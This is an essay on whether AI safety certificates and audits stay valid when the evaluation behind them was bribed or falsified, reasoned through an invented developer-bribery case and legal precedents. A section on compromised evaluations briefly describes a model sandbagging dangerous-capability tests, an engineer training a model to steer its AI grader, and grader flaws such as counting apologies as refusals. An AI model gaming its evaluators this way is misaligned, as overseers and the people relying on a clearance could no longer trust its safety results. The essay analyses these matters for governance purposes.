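# Whether an AI safety clearance is valid when the evaluation behind it was compromised

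## What an AI safety clearance is and how its evaluation can be compromised

An AI safety clearance is any certificate, approval, audit opinion or release decision that treats an AI system as safe enough for a stated use. It is based on an evaluation, in which a person, an organisation or a piece of software (the evaluator) tests the system or checks the developer's tests, and reports the findings. Customers, insurers, regulators and courts mostly cannot repeat those tests, so they rely on the clearance. If it turns out that the evaluator took a bribe or the developer supplied false data, the legal question is whether the clearance is still valid. No court appears to have ruled on this for an AI system. Courts and legislatures have dealt with it for other approvals that many people rely on, such as those for medicines, and anyone answering it for AI has to argue by analogy from those.

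In an invented case, a developer called Tarn wants to release a language model, T3, and hires an evaluation firm, Oxbow, for an ordinary fee. Oxbow's lead evaluator and a small team spend five weeks testing whether T3 can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Oxbow reports that the risk is acceptable. Tarn releases T3 in April, and by October 400 companies have bought access, including a hospital group that uses it to sort patient messages. Then a bank's fraud team discovers that in March an executive at Tarn paid the lead evaluator $150,000 through a consultancy. Nobody yet knows whether Tarn's board knew about the payment or whether it changed any test scores. The same evaluator also signed reports on models from two other developers, which paid only the normal fee.

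### Four kinds of clearance

What Tarn stands to lose in October depends on what sort of clearance it had.

The strictest kind of clearance is a certificate that the law requires before sale. The EU AI Act requires one for some high-risk systems. A notified body (an organisation designated under EU law to assess products) issues these certificates for at most four or five years, under the European Commission's *Article 44*. The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems start only on 2 December 2027, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Where a certificate is required, Tarn cannot lawfully sell its product without one.

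A favourable report from a licensed verifier can carry some legal weight, but it is not a permit. The verifier is a private body, called an independent verification organisation (IVO), that a government licenses to assess developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending in committee, would require the largest developers to retain an IVO, which would report at least every six months. These developers would have to undergo the assessment and respond to it. Lawmakers can decide how much legal weight a report carries. An April bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes the state's pilot programme, in which a developer could use its verification as evidence only in private suits over injury or property damage, and only if it had not materially misrepresented information to the verifier.

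No licence or legal duty backs the document that a voluntary outside audit produces. The White House accord of September 2026 is an example. Its signatories accepted outside auditing, but according to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it is not legally binding and sets up no government certification process. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. Any legal force such an audit has comes from private dealings, such as a sales contract in which Tarn promises that an independent firm has examined T3, or an insurance policy that an underwriter priced based on the audit.

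The last form of clearance is the developer's own release decision under its safety framework, a document that commits the company to testing for dangerous abilities before it releases a model. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lays out the usual steps. The developer lists the ways a model could cause serious harm, designs simpler stand-in tasks ("proxy tasks") for each, tries hard to get the model to perform them, and holds back the release if the model succeeds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, if a model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An outside evaluation like Oxbow's may inform this decision, but nobody outside the company grants the clearance.

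"Void" means without legal effect from the day of issue. The word fully applies only to the certificate, because only the certificate had the legal effect of permitting the sale. If a court holds the certificate void, T3 has been on the market without one since April. If a court held Oxbow's audit report or Tarn's release decision void, the report would still record Oxbow's opinion, and Tarn would still have made its decision. Such a ruling would not by itself stop T3 from running on the same servers for the same customers.

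For the audit and the release decision, and largely for the verifier's report too, it is better to ask who may still rely on the document, and for what, than whether it is void. Unlike voidness, reliance can vary from person to person and over time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that one benefit of a credible audit is that a company deploying AI can show afterwards that it took reasonable care. The hospital group could fairly use Oxbow's report this way, since it bought T3 in May without knowing about the bribe. Tarn would have far more trouble doing so, because one of its executives paid the bribe. A company that buys T3 in November, after the story has been widely reported, could hardly use the report this way at all.

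### Void, voidable, withdrawn, suspended

Lawyers distinguish void from voidable. A voidable clearance is effective until someone with the power to set it aside does so, and they may decide not to. The standard example comes from contract law. USLegal's *Voidable Law and Legal Definition* explains that when one side misleads the other by a fraudulent representation, there is a contract, but the misled party may choose to undo it.

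Withdrawal is an authority's or certifier's decision to end a clearance, either from then on or retroactively to the date it was issued. In a provision of American drug law close to Tarn's case, the U.S. Code's *Authority to withdraw approval of abbreviated drug applications* requires the health secretary to withdraw a generic drug's approval on finding that bribery or a material false statement helped to obtain it. Under this provision, Congress did not make even an approval obtained through bribery automatically void, but required a finding and a decision to withdraw it. Suspension is a temporary stop while the authority or certifier establishes the facts.

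If T3 had needed a certificate, these would have quite different results for Tarn and its 400 customers:

| The certificate is | Sales from April to October | Sales after October |
|---|---|---|
| Void | Unlawful from the start, even for customers and staff who knew nothing | Unlawful until Tarn obtains a new certificate |
| Voidable | Lawful unless a court or authority sets the certificate aside with effect from April | Lawful until someone sets it aside |
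| Withdrawn for the future only | Remain lawful | Unlawful from the date of the decision |
| Withdrawn back to its issue | Become unlawful, as if the certificate were void, but through a decision that Tarn can contest | Unlawful |
| Suspended | Remain lawful for the time being | Stop until the suspension ends |

The middle column is harder to apply to software. If Tarn had sold the hospital group a machine, the group could keep it after a withdrawal that applied only to the future. But Tarn runs T3 on its own computers and supplies it over the internet every day. If the law treats each day's access as a new supply, even the mildest form of withdrawal would cut the hospital group off the next day.

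### How an evaluation becomes compromised

An evaluation is compromised when something other than the system's safety could have influenced its result. The bribe is the clearest example. After taking the $150,000, the lead evaluator may have dropped the hardest tests, warned Tarn which tests were coming, or done the evaluation properly anyway. The evaluator and the person who paid the bribe are both at fault, but the junior testers, Oxbow's owners and the hospital may all be innocent. Tarn as a company may also be innocent if the executive acted alone, or might have been if the money had come from an outside investor who wanted a quick release.

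A developer can also compromise an evaluation by supplying false material, in which case the evaluator is honest and is one of the victims. Tarn might have sent Oxbow a more cautious version of T3 than the one it meant to sell, or left its worst internal results out of the file. The people at Tarn who knew would be to blame, and they may not include its board. Auditors currently have weak defences against this. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and they can rule out materially significant deception only at the highest level. Writing in January 2026, they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the upper two not yet feasible. By that assessment, no audit Tarn could have bought this spring would have ruled out such deception.

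A financial tie can compromise an evaluation without any deceit. Oxbow might earn most of its income from Tarn, or its staff might own Tarn shares, without anyone paying for a particular answer. Blame is hard to place because someone may have failed to disclose the tie, or the tie may be public and legal, and the individual testers may have done careful work throughout. Read literally, the definition of a compromised evaluation would cover every audit that a developer pays for, so anyone writing rules has to decide which financial ties to allow. For compliance audits, the U.S. House of Representatives bill allows an ordinary fee but prohibits payment that depends on the result. It also prohibits the auditor and developer from having any financial interest in each other.

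Pressure can compromise the work of evaluators who may have nothing to gain. Brundage and colleagues describe companies pressing their own safety teams to narrow a test's scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Outside assessors are also exposed to pressure, since developers have considerable say over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information. The manager who applies the pressure is at fault, and the tester who gives in may be partly at fault too. Capture happens more slowly, as an evaluator or regulator develops a lasting tendency to serve those it evaluates, with or without illegal payment. It may involve no single identifiable act and break no rule. Accusations of bias do not always concern money or allege favouritism towards developers. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*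 that Trump administration officials long distrusted the leading outside evaluators because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI down.

The grader can also compromise an evaluation. Evaluators often use software, sometimes another AI model, to score a model's answers. The Frontier Model Forum reports that when outside assessors re-run a developer's tests, they sometimes find implementation errors or scoring methods with biases that nobody had noticed. If Oxbow's grader counts every answer containing an apology as a refusal, T3 could apologise, explain how to grow the pathogen anyway, and receive a perfect safety score. In that case nobody would have lied, whoever built or checked the grader would have been careless at worst, and Tarn might have had no idea. But if an engineer altered the scoring rule, or trained T3 to put phrases in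 its answers that steer the grader, that engineer is at fault and Oxbow is a victim.

The model itself can also compromise an evaluation if it recognises the test and behaves differently. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes one form of this, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Unless someone at Tarn trained T3 to sandbag, every human involved may be innocent. The law would then have no culprit of the usual kind, since a model is not a legal person.

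### Honest evaluations that were weak or wrong

Many evaluations give a wrong answer even though nothing has corrupted them. Barnett and Thiergart give an early example. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a set of software flaws known as buffer overflows. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. An evaluator who had certified the model as a poor hacker based on the first result would have been badly mistaken, despite being honest and competent by the standards of the day. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test shows the minimum a model can do, so failing one does not prove that the model lacks the ability.

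Every clearance that treats a model as safe because testers could not make it do something dangerous rests on the assumptions that they thought of the relevant dangers, chose proxy tasks that were good stand-ins, and got the best performance out of the model. Any of these assumptions can be wrong even when the testers act in good faith. A finding can also be correct when the evaluator makes it but soon go out of date because the developer has changed the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when a key condition fails. This is a sensible rule for outdated findings, but it does not address misconduct.

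An evaluation is therefore compromised if something other than the model's safety could influence the result, even if the result is accurate. Oxbow's bribed evaluator may have assessed T3 correctly, but the evaluation was still compromised because the bribe could have influenced the result. In practice, it can be hard to tell a compromised evaluation from a weak one. When a model scores low on a hacking test, the records look the same whether the testers gave it poor tools, which makes the evaluation weak, or the model held back, which makes it compromised. Graders raise a similar difficulty because every scoring rule is a little crude, and it can be hard to tell when a rule is crude enough to count as broken.

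Tarn's bribe is a clear case of a compromised evaluation, and there are three positions on what it does to the clearance. The first is that a corrupted evaluation gives no clearance at all, so T3 has been without one since April. The second is that the clearance stands until an authority with the power to withdraw it does so. The third is that the clearance is invalid only if the fault was material, meaning that it changed the result or could realistically have changed it.

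## The view that a corrupted evaluation gives no clearance at all

The best-known statement of this view comes from an English dispute over a rent increase of about four shillings a week. A 1954 housing law let landlords raise the rent if they had done enough repairs. A landlord could show this by serving a declaration on the tenant, who then had 28 days to challenge it in court. Lazarus Estates, a company that owned a block of flats in London, served a declaration that included £300 of repairs to the building. Violet Beasley, one of the tenants, did not challenge it within the 28 days, but she never paid the increase. When the company sued, she said that nobody had done the £300 of work, and the county court judge held that she was too late to argue this.

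In the Court of Appeal's *Lazarus Estates Ltd v Beasley* (1956), Lord Justice Denning rejected the landlord's argument that no civil court could look behind its declaration, even if it was fraudulent. He noted that a magistrate could fine the landlord only £30, which the extra rent would cover many times over. He wrote that "No Court in this land will allow a person to keep an advantage" obtained by fraud. Neither a court's judgment nor a minister's order could stand if obtained that way, because "fraud unravels everything". If Beasley proved her allegation, the declaration was "a nullity and void". French lawyers have a similar maxim, that fraud corrupts everything (*fraus omnia corrumpit*).

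Denning's point about profit applies with more force to Tarn. If six months of T3 sales brought in $40 million, a $2 million fine for bribery would leave Tarn with most of that money. Voiding the clearance retroactively to April would put all of those sales in question. The principle also extends beyond official permits to contracts, which Denning included among the things that fraud undoes. An insurer that had cut Tarn's premium because of Oxbow's report could argue that Tarn is not entitled to keep the discount.

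Late discovery of the corruption is a weak defence for a clearance. According to the Law Gazette, the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Takhar v Gracefield Developments* that people who ask a court to set aside a judgment for fraud do not have to show that they could not have discovered the fraud earlier with reasonable care. By analogy, Tarn could not save a certificate by arguing that the regulator should have noticed the payment in March.

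But Denning was writing about a landlord accused of its own fraud. The hospital group that bought T3 in May deceived nobody, and Denning had no reason to consider an innocent third party who had relied on the declaration. The principle also doesn't clearly cover a bribed evaluator whose report was true. American law on biased judges is more relevant to that problem.

### Judges with money at stake

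In *Tumey v Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Mayor Pugh of the village of North College Hill, who tried people for possessing alcohol during Prohibition. Pugh received $12 in costs for convicting Tumey and would have received nothing for acquitting him. These fees added about $100 a month to the mayor's salary, and the village took a share of the fines. Tumey objected before the trial, but Pugh went ahead, convicted him and fined him $100.

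The state argued that the evidence clearly showed Tumey's guilt and that Pugh had imposed only the minimum fine. Chief Justice Taft answered that Tumey had a right to an impartial judge whatever the evidence against him. Taft accepted that some mayors would never let $12 affect them, but his test was whether the arrangement offered "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge". The Court reversed the conviction without finding that the money had influenced Pugh. In *Ward v Monroeville* (1972), it applied the same test where the village, rather than the mayor personally, depended on the fines.

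Later cases called this structural error. American appeal courts usually let a judgment stand if a mistake at trial did not affect the result, which lawyers call harmless error. A structural error is so basic that the court sets the judgment aside without asking whether it affected the result.

The U.S. Supreme Court explained why a biased judge belongs in this category in *Williams v Pennsylvania* (2016). As district attorney of Philadelphia, Ronald Castille had approved a request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Almost three decades later, as chief justice of Pennsylvania, Castille refused to step aside from the case and joined a ruling that reinstated the death sentence. Five other Pennsylvania justices agreed with the result, so his vote was not needed. The U.S. Supreme Court set the ruling aside anyway, over three dissents.

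The U.S. Supreme Court majority's main reason was that judges on a panel exchange arguments before they vote, so one member's influence on the others "can never be measured with precision". According to the official summary of the decision, the Court considered it "neither possible nor productive" to ask whether the judge had swayed colleagues. The majority also thought that the appearance of bias damages the whole court's reputation. When Pennsylvania objected that a rehearing might not help because the remaining judges had already heard Castille's views, the majority replied that an imperfect remedy was better than none.

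### Does the same reason apply to a safety evaluator?

Much of the evidence depends on the evaluator's judgment. Oxbow's lead evaluator spent five weeks deciding which attacks to try on T3 and when to give up on each. As Barnett and Thiergart's GPT-4 Turbo example showed, a hacking score can depend heavily on decisions like these. A bribed evaluator could stop at the first low score and leave a file in which every number was correct. Nobody could tell from the file whether the evaluator stopped because of the money or ran out of ideas. Even if the junior testers were honest, that wouldn't settle the question, because the lead evaluator chose their work.

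Unlike a death sentence, Oxbow's conclusion is about something a laboratory can test. Whether T3 can help someone make a biological weapon is a fact about T3, and a second firm can investigate it in November if Tarn has kept a copy of the version it released. A second test could show that Oxbow's conclusion was wrong. It would be harder to show that the bribe was harmless, since two firms may agree only because both missed the same ability. The harm from a bribed evaluator is therefore hard to measure, but probably easier to measure than the harm from a biased judge, so the argument for never asking about that harm is weaker here.

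Another difference is that Tumey was in the room and could object, while the people T3 might harm took no part in its evaluation. Oxbow's corruption favoured the only other party to the evaluation, so nobody present had any interest in complaining. That seems to me a reason for a stricter rule than the one for judges. The argument can draw only on the reasons behind the rule for judges, however, because the constitutional right to an impartial judge restrains governments, and a private testing firm does not violate it by taking a bribe.

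These cases support not requiring proof that corruption changed the result, but even for judges they do not establish that the judgment never existed. Taft wrote that at common law a judge's financial interest made a decision "voidable", and in both Tumey and Williams a higher court had to set the decision aside. The closest model for a clearance that loses its effect retroactively, from the day it was issued, is in American rules on vehicle emissions.

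### How an emission certificate becomes void

Nobody may sell a new vehicle in the United States without a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). EPA's *MotorScience and Chi Zheng Clean Air Act Settlement* (2013) describes the procedure. The maker groups its vehicles into engine families with similar emissions, tests one representative vehicle from each family, and sends the results to the agency, which issues the certificate if the application appears to meet the requirements. As with an AI evaluation, a tested example represents the products the company sells, and the authority relies heavily on the company's reports.

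The agency can end a certificate in several ways. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*, a maker whose certificate is revoked needs a new one before it sells any more of the vehicles, but revocation does not affect vehicles it no longer possesses. Voiding also covers vehicles the maker sold before the decision. If a maker has built 10,000 motorcycles and sold 9,000, revocation stops the sale of the remaining 1,000. Voiding makes all 10,000 uncertified, and the maker may face civil or criminal penalties for the 9,000 it sold.

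For T3, revocation alone could stop the whole service, so voiding the clearance would mainly add liability for April to October. If Tarn had let customers download the model, their copies would be much more like the 9,000 motorcycles.

Rules in the Code of Federal Regulations differ on when the agency can void a certificate. An older one, section 86.442-78, covers makers that knowingly submit false information, knowingly spoil test data or commit fraud, but only if these acts "contribute substantially" to the agency's decision to issue the certificate. The newer section 86.1850-01, *Denial, suspension or revocation of certificate of conformity*, is stricter because knowingly submitting false or incomplete information is enough by itself. Other fraudulent acts count only if they resulted in the certificate. Under a parallel rule for other engines, *What decisions may EPA make regarding a certificate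 of conformity?*, the agency can void a certificate for intentional falsehood, or merely for failing to keep the required records.

Under these newer rules, the agency can often void a certificate without proving that an honest application would have failed. This is close to the view that corruption alone is enough to void it.

### The MotorScience certificates

On 29 June 2010 the EPA voided 12 certificates held by four American importers of Chinese off-road vehicles. All four had used the same consultant, MotorScience, to arrange the tests and prepare the applications. It was the first time the agency had voided certificates for such recreational vehicles and only the second time for any vehicle, according to Powersports Business' *EPA halts import of up to 200,000 vehicles* (2010).

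MotorScience submitted test results from a different vehicle, a simpler fraud than Volkswagen's later one, in which the cars' software detected the test. According to the letter that EPA (2010) sent to one importer, Peace Industry Group, the company's application described a 147 cc Peace all-terrain vehicle, but the laboratory had tested a 150 cc motorcycle from another manufacturer. The laboratory's reports were six or seven pages long and had a stamp and handwritten notes identifying the vehicle, but the agency received only two pages, without the stamp or notes. MotorScience admitted to deliberately hiding the vehicle's identity. Sending Oxbow a more cautious version of T3 would be the same kind of deception.

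Peace offered later emission tests that it said showed its vehicles met the standards. EPA called this testing "not relevant" because it did not explain the false information. EPA also said that the tests covered a different model year and that Peace had not shown the vehicles to be identical, so the agency never had to decide how to treat a passing retest of identical vehicles.

There is a good reason to refuse even a perfect late test, since accepting one would reward makers for skipping the original. Suppose that testing an engine family properly costs $20,000 and that one false application in twenty is discovered. If a late clean test could rescue the certificate, a maker that skipped testing would pay the $20,000 only when caught, or $1,000 on average, while honest makers would pay the full amount every time. An AI developer would have the same incentive if it could bribe its way through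 an evaluation and commission a real one only if caught.

The importers may not have known what MotorScience was doing. Another importer, Loncin, told the agency that the consultant had "probably submitted" wrong information about an exhaust system (EPA 2010). In a later lawsuit, which was settled, the government alleged that MotorScience had not even given its clients copies of the applications (EPA 2013). The importers lost their certificates anyway, because MotorScience was their authorised representative and the agency treated its acts as theirs. On that approach, Tarn could not keep a certificate by showing that one executive had paid the bribe without the board's knowledge.

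Nobody knows how much pollution the fraud caused. The settlement covered 24,478 vehicles, far fewer than the 200,000 in the trade press headline. EPA said it lacked emission data for these vehicles because MotorScience had never properly tested them. Limited later testing found some well over the standards for hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides. As in *Williams*, the evidence that would have shown the effect of the misconduct is missing because of the misconduct.

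The certificates covered the 2006 and 2007 model years, so revoking them in June 2010 would probably have stopped few further sales. Voiding them made every past sale a violation, with a civil penalty of up to $32,500 per vehicle. At that rate, the penalty for 24,478 vehicles would be almost $800 million. MotorScience and its owner accepted a judgment for $3.55 million and agreed to pay another $60,000.

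### Who decides that the clearance is void

Even these rules do not void a certificate automatically. Each provides that the agency "may" void it, and EPA has used that power selectively. MotorScience, a consultant, had submitted hundreds of applications, and companies had imported millions of vehicles under the resulting certificates. According to EPA, MotorScience had reused one vehicle's results for "countless" dissimilar ones, yet the agency voided only 12 certificates in 2010. EPA's *Actions to Void Certificates for Vehicle and Engines* lists many more voided certificates from later years, but only 11 letters voiding certificates between 2010 and 2022. If a false test meant that a certificate had never existed, all the affected certificates would have been void without a letter. EPA also lets owners keep using the vehicles. This protects innocent buyers, but it is hard to reconcile with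 treating the certificate as worthless for every purpose.

Under a related rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency must reinstate a voided certificate if the maker shows, before any hearing, that the decision to void it rested on erroneous information. "Void" in these rules describes the retroactive effect of the agency's decision, and that decision can be wrong.

Somebody therefore has to establish the facts, which takes time. EPA began investigating MotorScience in 2008. It notified Peace in July 2009, gave the company 30 days to respond, received a reply in August and voided the certificates ten months later. Peace could still ask for a hearing. Denning was also cautious. He wrote that a court is careful not to find fraud unless it is "distinctly pleaded and proved", and he concluded only that Beasley should be allowed to raise the allegation.

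Many facts in Tarn's case would need to be established. The executive might say, for example, that the $150,000 was for genuine consulting work. If each of the 400 customers could decide alone whether the payment was a bribe, those that wanted to escape an expensive contract would have a strong incentive to say it was, and those that depended on T3 would have a strong incentive to disagree.

It would also matter who paid the bribe. The emission rules deal with misconduct by the manufacturer or people acting for it. If an outside investor had bribed Oxbow without Tarn's knowledge, those rules would not clearly apply, and Denning's words about a person keeping the proceeds of fraud would apply less easily. The reasoning in *Tumey* would apply better, because it depends on the temptation facing the judge and not on who created it.

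A defender of voidness can reply that a forged banknote is worthless even before anyone notices the forgery. On this account, T3 never had a clearance, and the authority merely discovers this, however long its investigation takes. That is a fair answer to whether Tarn should pay for its sales since April. But it is little help to the hospital group in June, which has a certificate that looks valid and no way to learn about the payment. The hospital group can only treat the clearance as good until someone with the power to investigate makes a finding.

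## The view that a clearance stands until an authority withdraws it

On this view, the hospital group had a valid clearance in June because nobody with the power to withdraw it had done so. The bribe gives the authority a reason, and perhaps a duty, to withdraw T3's certificate.

One argument for this view is that it protects people who rely on certificates. Buyers cannot discover a secret payment, so if one made a certificate invalid from the start, careful buyers would be no safer than careless ones. Buyers of honestly tested models would also worry, because their certificates look the same. Another argument is that accusations of corruption can be false. A rival would win customers from Tarn if people believed that T3 had no clearance, so somebody neutral should hear Tarn's side before the certificate loses its effect.

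### The order to buy Kathleen Smith's house

The House of Lords (1956), then Britain's highest court, rejected an argument much like Beasley's soon after Denning's ruling. Kathleen Smith owned a house and about eight and a half acres at Holbeach in Lincolnshire. In August 1948 East Elloe Rural District Council made an order to buy the property against her will, and the Minister of Health confirmed it in November. The council's builders then demolished the house and built new ones. The statute gave owners six weeks to challenge an order in court on certain grounds, and otherwise nobody could question it "in any legal proceedings whatsoever". Smith sued the council, the ministry and the council's clerk in July 1954, more than five years late, alleging bad faith.

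Smith's lawyers answered that an order made in bad faith was a nullity, so a statute protecting orders did not protect this one. The judges rejected this argument by three votes to two. Viscount Simonds pointed out that bad faith does not show on the face of an order, so a court would have to try the allegation to find out whether the statute barred the trial. Lord Radcliffe called the argument a play on the word "nullity". He wrote that an order made in bad faith "bears no brand of invalidity upon its forehead" and remains as effective as any other until someone gets a court to quash it.

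Radcliffe's remark is also a reply to the comparison with a forged banknote. An expert can detect a forged note by examining it, but would find nothing wrong with T3's certificate, because the only trace of the corruption is in somebody's bank records.

This certainty was hard on Smith, whose time to challenge the order had run out. The order stood for good, whatever the council had done. Lord Morton, who voted against her, accepted that a family could lose its home because of a council's grudge and never get the order set aside. All five judges let her sue Pywell for damages, which Simonds thought might make the injustice smaller than it looked. Lord Reid, dissenting, doubted that Parliament would protect ratepayers from loss by "hushing up a scandal". Lord Somervell, also dissenting, objected that a victim of an honest breach of the rules had six weeks to go to court, while a victim of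 fraud had no time at all. The Spectator (1956) called the ruling "so encouraging to dishonest officials", and according to Hansard (1956), the record of parliamentary debates, the MP Hector Hughes asked the Attorney-General to legislate.

A defender of this view can keep Radcliffe's point and drop the time limit. If T3's certificate stands until someone withdraws it, someone must still be able to withdraw it when the corruption comes to light. The payment to Oxbow's evaluator came out about six months after the release, but a six-week limit would have put the certificate beyond challenge by mid-June.

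### A petrol blend and the fear of losing approval

In Smith's case, a citizen challenged an official decision. American courts have also decided when an agency may withdraw its own approval from a company that wants to keep it.

In the D.C. Circuit case *American Methyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1984), American Methyl had spent nearly $1 million on Petrocoal, a blend of petrol and methanol. A new fuel like this needed a waiver from EPA, and to get one the maker had to show that the fuel would not cause cars to fail emission standards. EPA granted the waiver in September 1981. Carmakers objected that December, and in February 1983 they sent data suggesting that cars running on Petrocoal gave off too much hydrocarbon vapour. In March 1984 EPA proposed to revoke the waiver. American Methyl said its sales, until then at a record high, virtually stopped within months, although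 EPA had not yet decided whether to revoke it.

The court held that EPA could not revoke the waiver. Congress had provided a different procedure for fuels already on sale, which required the agency to weigh the scientific and economic evidence and make formal findings. Judge Wilkey argued that few companies would invest in a better fuel if the agency could take it off the market at any time and make them prove their case again. He also thought that an agency would examine an application more carefully if it could not easily take back the waiver.

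That second argument matters for AI, because an authority that can cancel a certificate at will has less reason to insist on thorough testing before release. But the Petrocoal case gives the argument little support. The carmakers had also challenged the original waiver in court, and the D.C. Circuit set it aside in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1985). EPA had apparently had no rational basis for concluding that Petrocoal would keep cars within the limits over their useful life, and the fuel had narrowly failed the test that EPA used instead of long-distance driving. By the time of that ruling, EPA had still not started the procedure that the court had told it to use. Even though nobody had alleged corruption, a waiver that EPA should never have granted had lasted more than three and a half years.

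Wilkey wrote in a footnote that the court expressed no view on whether EPA could revoke a waiver "obtained through fraud, ex parte contacts, or other misconduct". (Ex parte contacts are private dealings between a decision-maker and one side.) Another agency tried to rely on that footnote thirty years later.

### The knee device that the FDA cleared and then stopped

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a new medical device skip the longest form of review if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. ReGen Biologics sought this shorter review for its Collagen Scaffold, a crescent of cattle collagen that surgeons would put into a damaged knee to support new tissue. The FDA refused the company's first two applications, filed in 2005 and late 2006.

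Four members of Congress from New Jersey then wrote to the FDA's commissioner with concerns about the review. People from ReGen met the commissioner and Daniel Schultz, who ran the FDA's device centre. The refusal stood, but Schultz told them they could apply again with further changes. ReGen did so in July 2008, and the staff reviewers recommended a third refusal. Schultz instead asked a panel of outside experts, which concluded that the scaffold was as safe and effective as the devices ReGen had compared it with. He cleared it in December.

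In March 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that political pressure had skewed the review. A group of FDA employees wrote to President Obama accusing Schultz and the commissioner of improperly influencing the result. A new acting commissioner ordered an internal inquiry, which in September reported "multiple departures from processes, procedures, and practices" and criticised ReGen's access to senior officials and its role in the panel's proceedings. The inquiry recommended re-evaluating the device, though it did not conclude that the decision had been compromised.

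A new FDA team found that the scaffold was not equivalent to the older devices. A second panel generally considered it safe but had some doubts about whether it worked. The FDA told ReGen in October 2010 that the clearance had been an error, and rescinded the clearance in March 2011. ReGen had to take the scaffold off the market and later went bankrupt. Its successor, Ivy Sports Medicine, continued the lawsuit.

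In *Ivy Sports Medicine, LLC v. Burwell* (2014), the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for Ivy without deciding whether the scaffold worked. Judge Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that rescinding the clearance had in effect moved the scaffold into the most restricted class of devices. Congress had provided a procedure for reclassifying a device, which required the FDA to publish its proposal and let people comment. The FDA admitted it could have used this procedure, and Kavanaugh held that it could not avoid doing so by claiming an unwritten power to correct mistakes. He thought comments help an agency avoid errors and treat companies fairly.

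The FDA also relied on Wilkey's footnote, arguing that its inquiry had uncovered the sort of misconduct he had in mind. Kavanaugh doubted that the footnote had created an exception at all. If it had, he wrote, the exception "poses a high bar" and requires "some clear legal or ethical violation". The FDA's own report had called the contacts between members of Congress and officials "not inappropriate", and other members of Congress had pressed the agency to reverse the clearance. The report had found no evidence that mistakes in the panel's proceedings affected the decision. No one had disciplined a senior FDA official, a ReGen executive or a member of Congress. Kavanaugh reasoned that if there had been misconduct, someone must have committed it, and the FDA had not identified anyone who had.

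This last argument is weaker than it looks, because agencies have their own reasons for not disciplining their leaders, and a rule that requires a named culprit could reward an agency for protecting one. The rule would also be hard to apply to a broken grader, where there may be no culprit. Tarn's case would be easier. If the authority could prove that an executive had secretly paid the lead evaluator $150,000, that would surely count as a clear legal or ethical violation. But the court never decided whether the exception exists, so an authority that relied on it to cancel T3's certificate overnight, instead of using the cancellation procedure already in the law, might lose in court.

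### Judge Pillard's dissent

Judge Pillard started from a point both sides accepted, that an agency with the power to make a decision can normally correct it. Congress can take that power away, but she did not think it had done so here. She read the reclassification procedure as dealing with new information about a device, whereas the FDA's complaint was that the clearance had been wrong when it was issued. The FDA said it had rescinded about 50 such clearances before and had never used that procedure to do it.

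She also thought the majority's argument about accuracy was backwards. The FDA clears these devices without public comment, which is one reason it makes mistakes. The ruling would make bad approvals "easy to make and cumbersome and slow to correct". Mistakes could also multiply, because a manufacturer can use one cleared device as the comparison for the next. The same could happen if Tarn got its next model cleared by showing that it resembled T3.

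Pillard has the better argument about incentives. It makes little sense to let an agency issue a clearance quickly in private and then require a long public procedure to undo it. Kavanaugh answered that the FDA could still reclassify a device quickly, and that agencies can skip public comment in some situations where this is necessary. Mullen (2014), in *Court of Appeals Holds that FDA Does Not Have Inherent Authority*, adds that Congress changed the procedure in 2012, so the FDA can now reclassify a device by order, which may be less work than a regulation. The judges disagreed about what Congress meant by a law that never mentioned rescinding a clearance. A law on AI certificates can avoid this dispute by stating who may withdraw one, on what grounds and by what steps.

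### German law on decisions obtained by bribery

Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has similar rules for official decisions in general. Under section 43, a decision remains effective until an authority withdraws or annuls it, or it expires. A decision that is invalid under section 44 has no effect. To be invalid, a decision must usually contain a very grave error that is obvious to anyone who considers all the circumstances. This test is close to Radcliffe's brand on the forehead. Section 44 also lists some specific cases of invalidity, such as a written decision that does not identify the authority that issued it. A decision is usually not invalid merely because an official took part whom the law excludes from the matter.

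A secret bribe would normally fail the test of being apparent. A lawyer might argue that bribery falls under one of the listed cases, a decision that offends against morality. But the Act mentions bribery by name in section 48, which deals with withdrawal, and this suggests that a bribed decision normally stands until an authority withdraws it.

Section 48 lets an authority withdraw an unlawful decision, either for the future or back to the day it was issued, even when the time for appeals has passed. If the decision granted money, the authority may have to leave it in place when the holder has reasonably relied on it, for instance by spending the money. If it granted something else, such as a permit, the authority can withdraw it but must compensate the holder for losses from relying on it, as far as that reliance deserves protection. A holder who obtained the decision by bribery, threats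 or false pretences can claim neither protection. The authority normally has one year to act after it learns the facts, but that limit does not apply to such a holder.

Under these rules, an authority in T3 could withdraw the certificate with effect from April and pay Tarn nothing, if the law treated the executive's bribe as Tarn's own. If an outside investor had paid the bribe without Tarn's knowledge, Tarn would have a claim to compensation. A rule that made the certificate void from the start could not easily make this distinction, since the certificate would be equally worthless in both cases. However, Section 48 covers only unlawful decisions, so if the bribed evaluator had reached the right answer, the authority might have to explain what was unlawful about the certificate.

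### The American generic drug scandal

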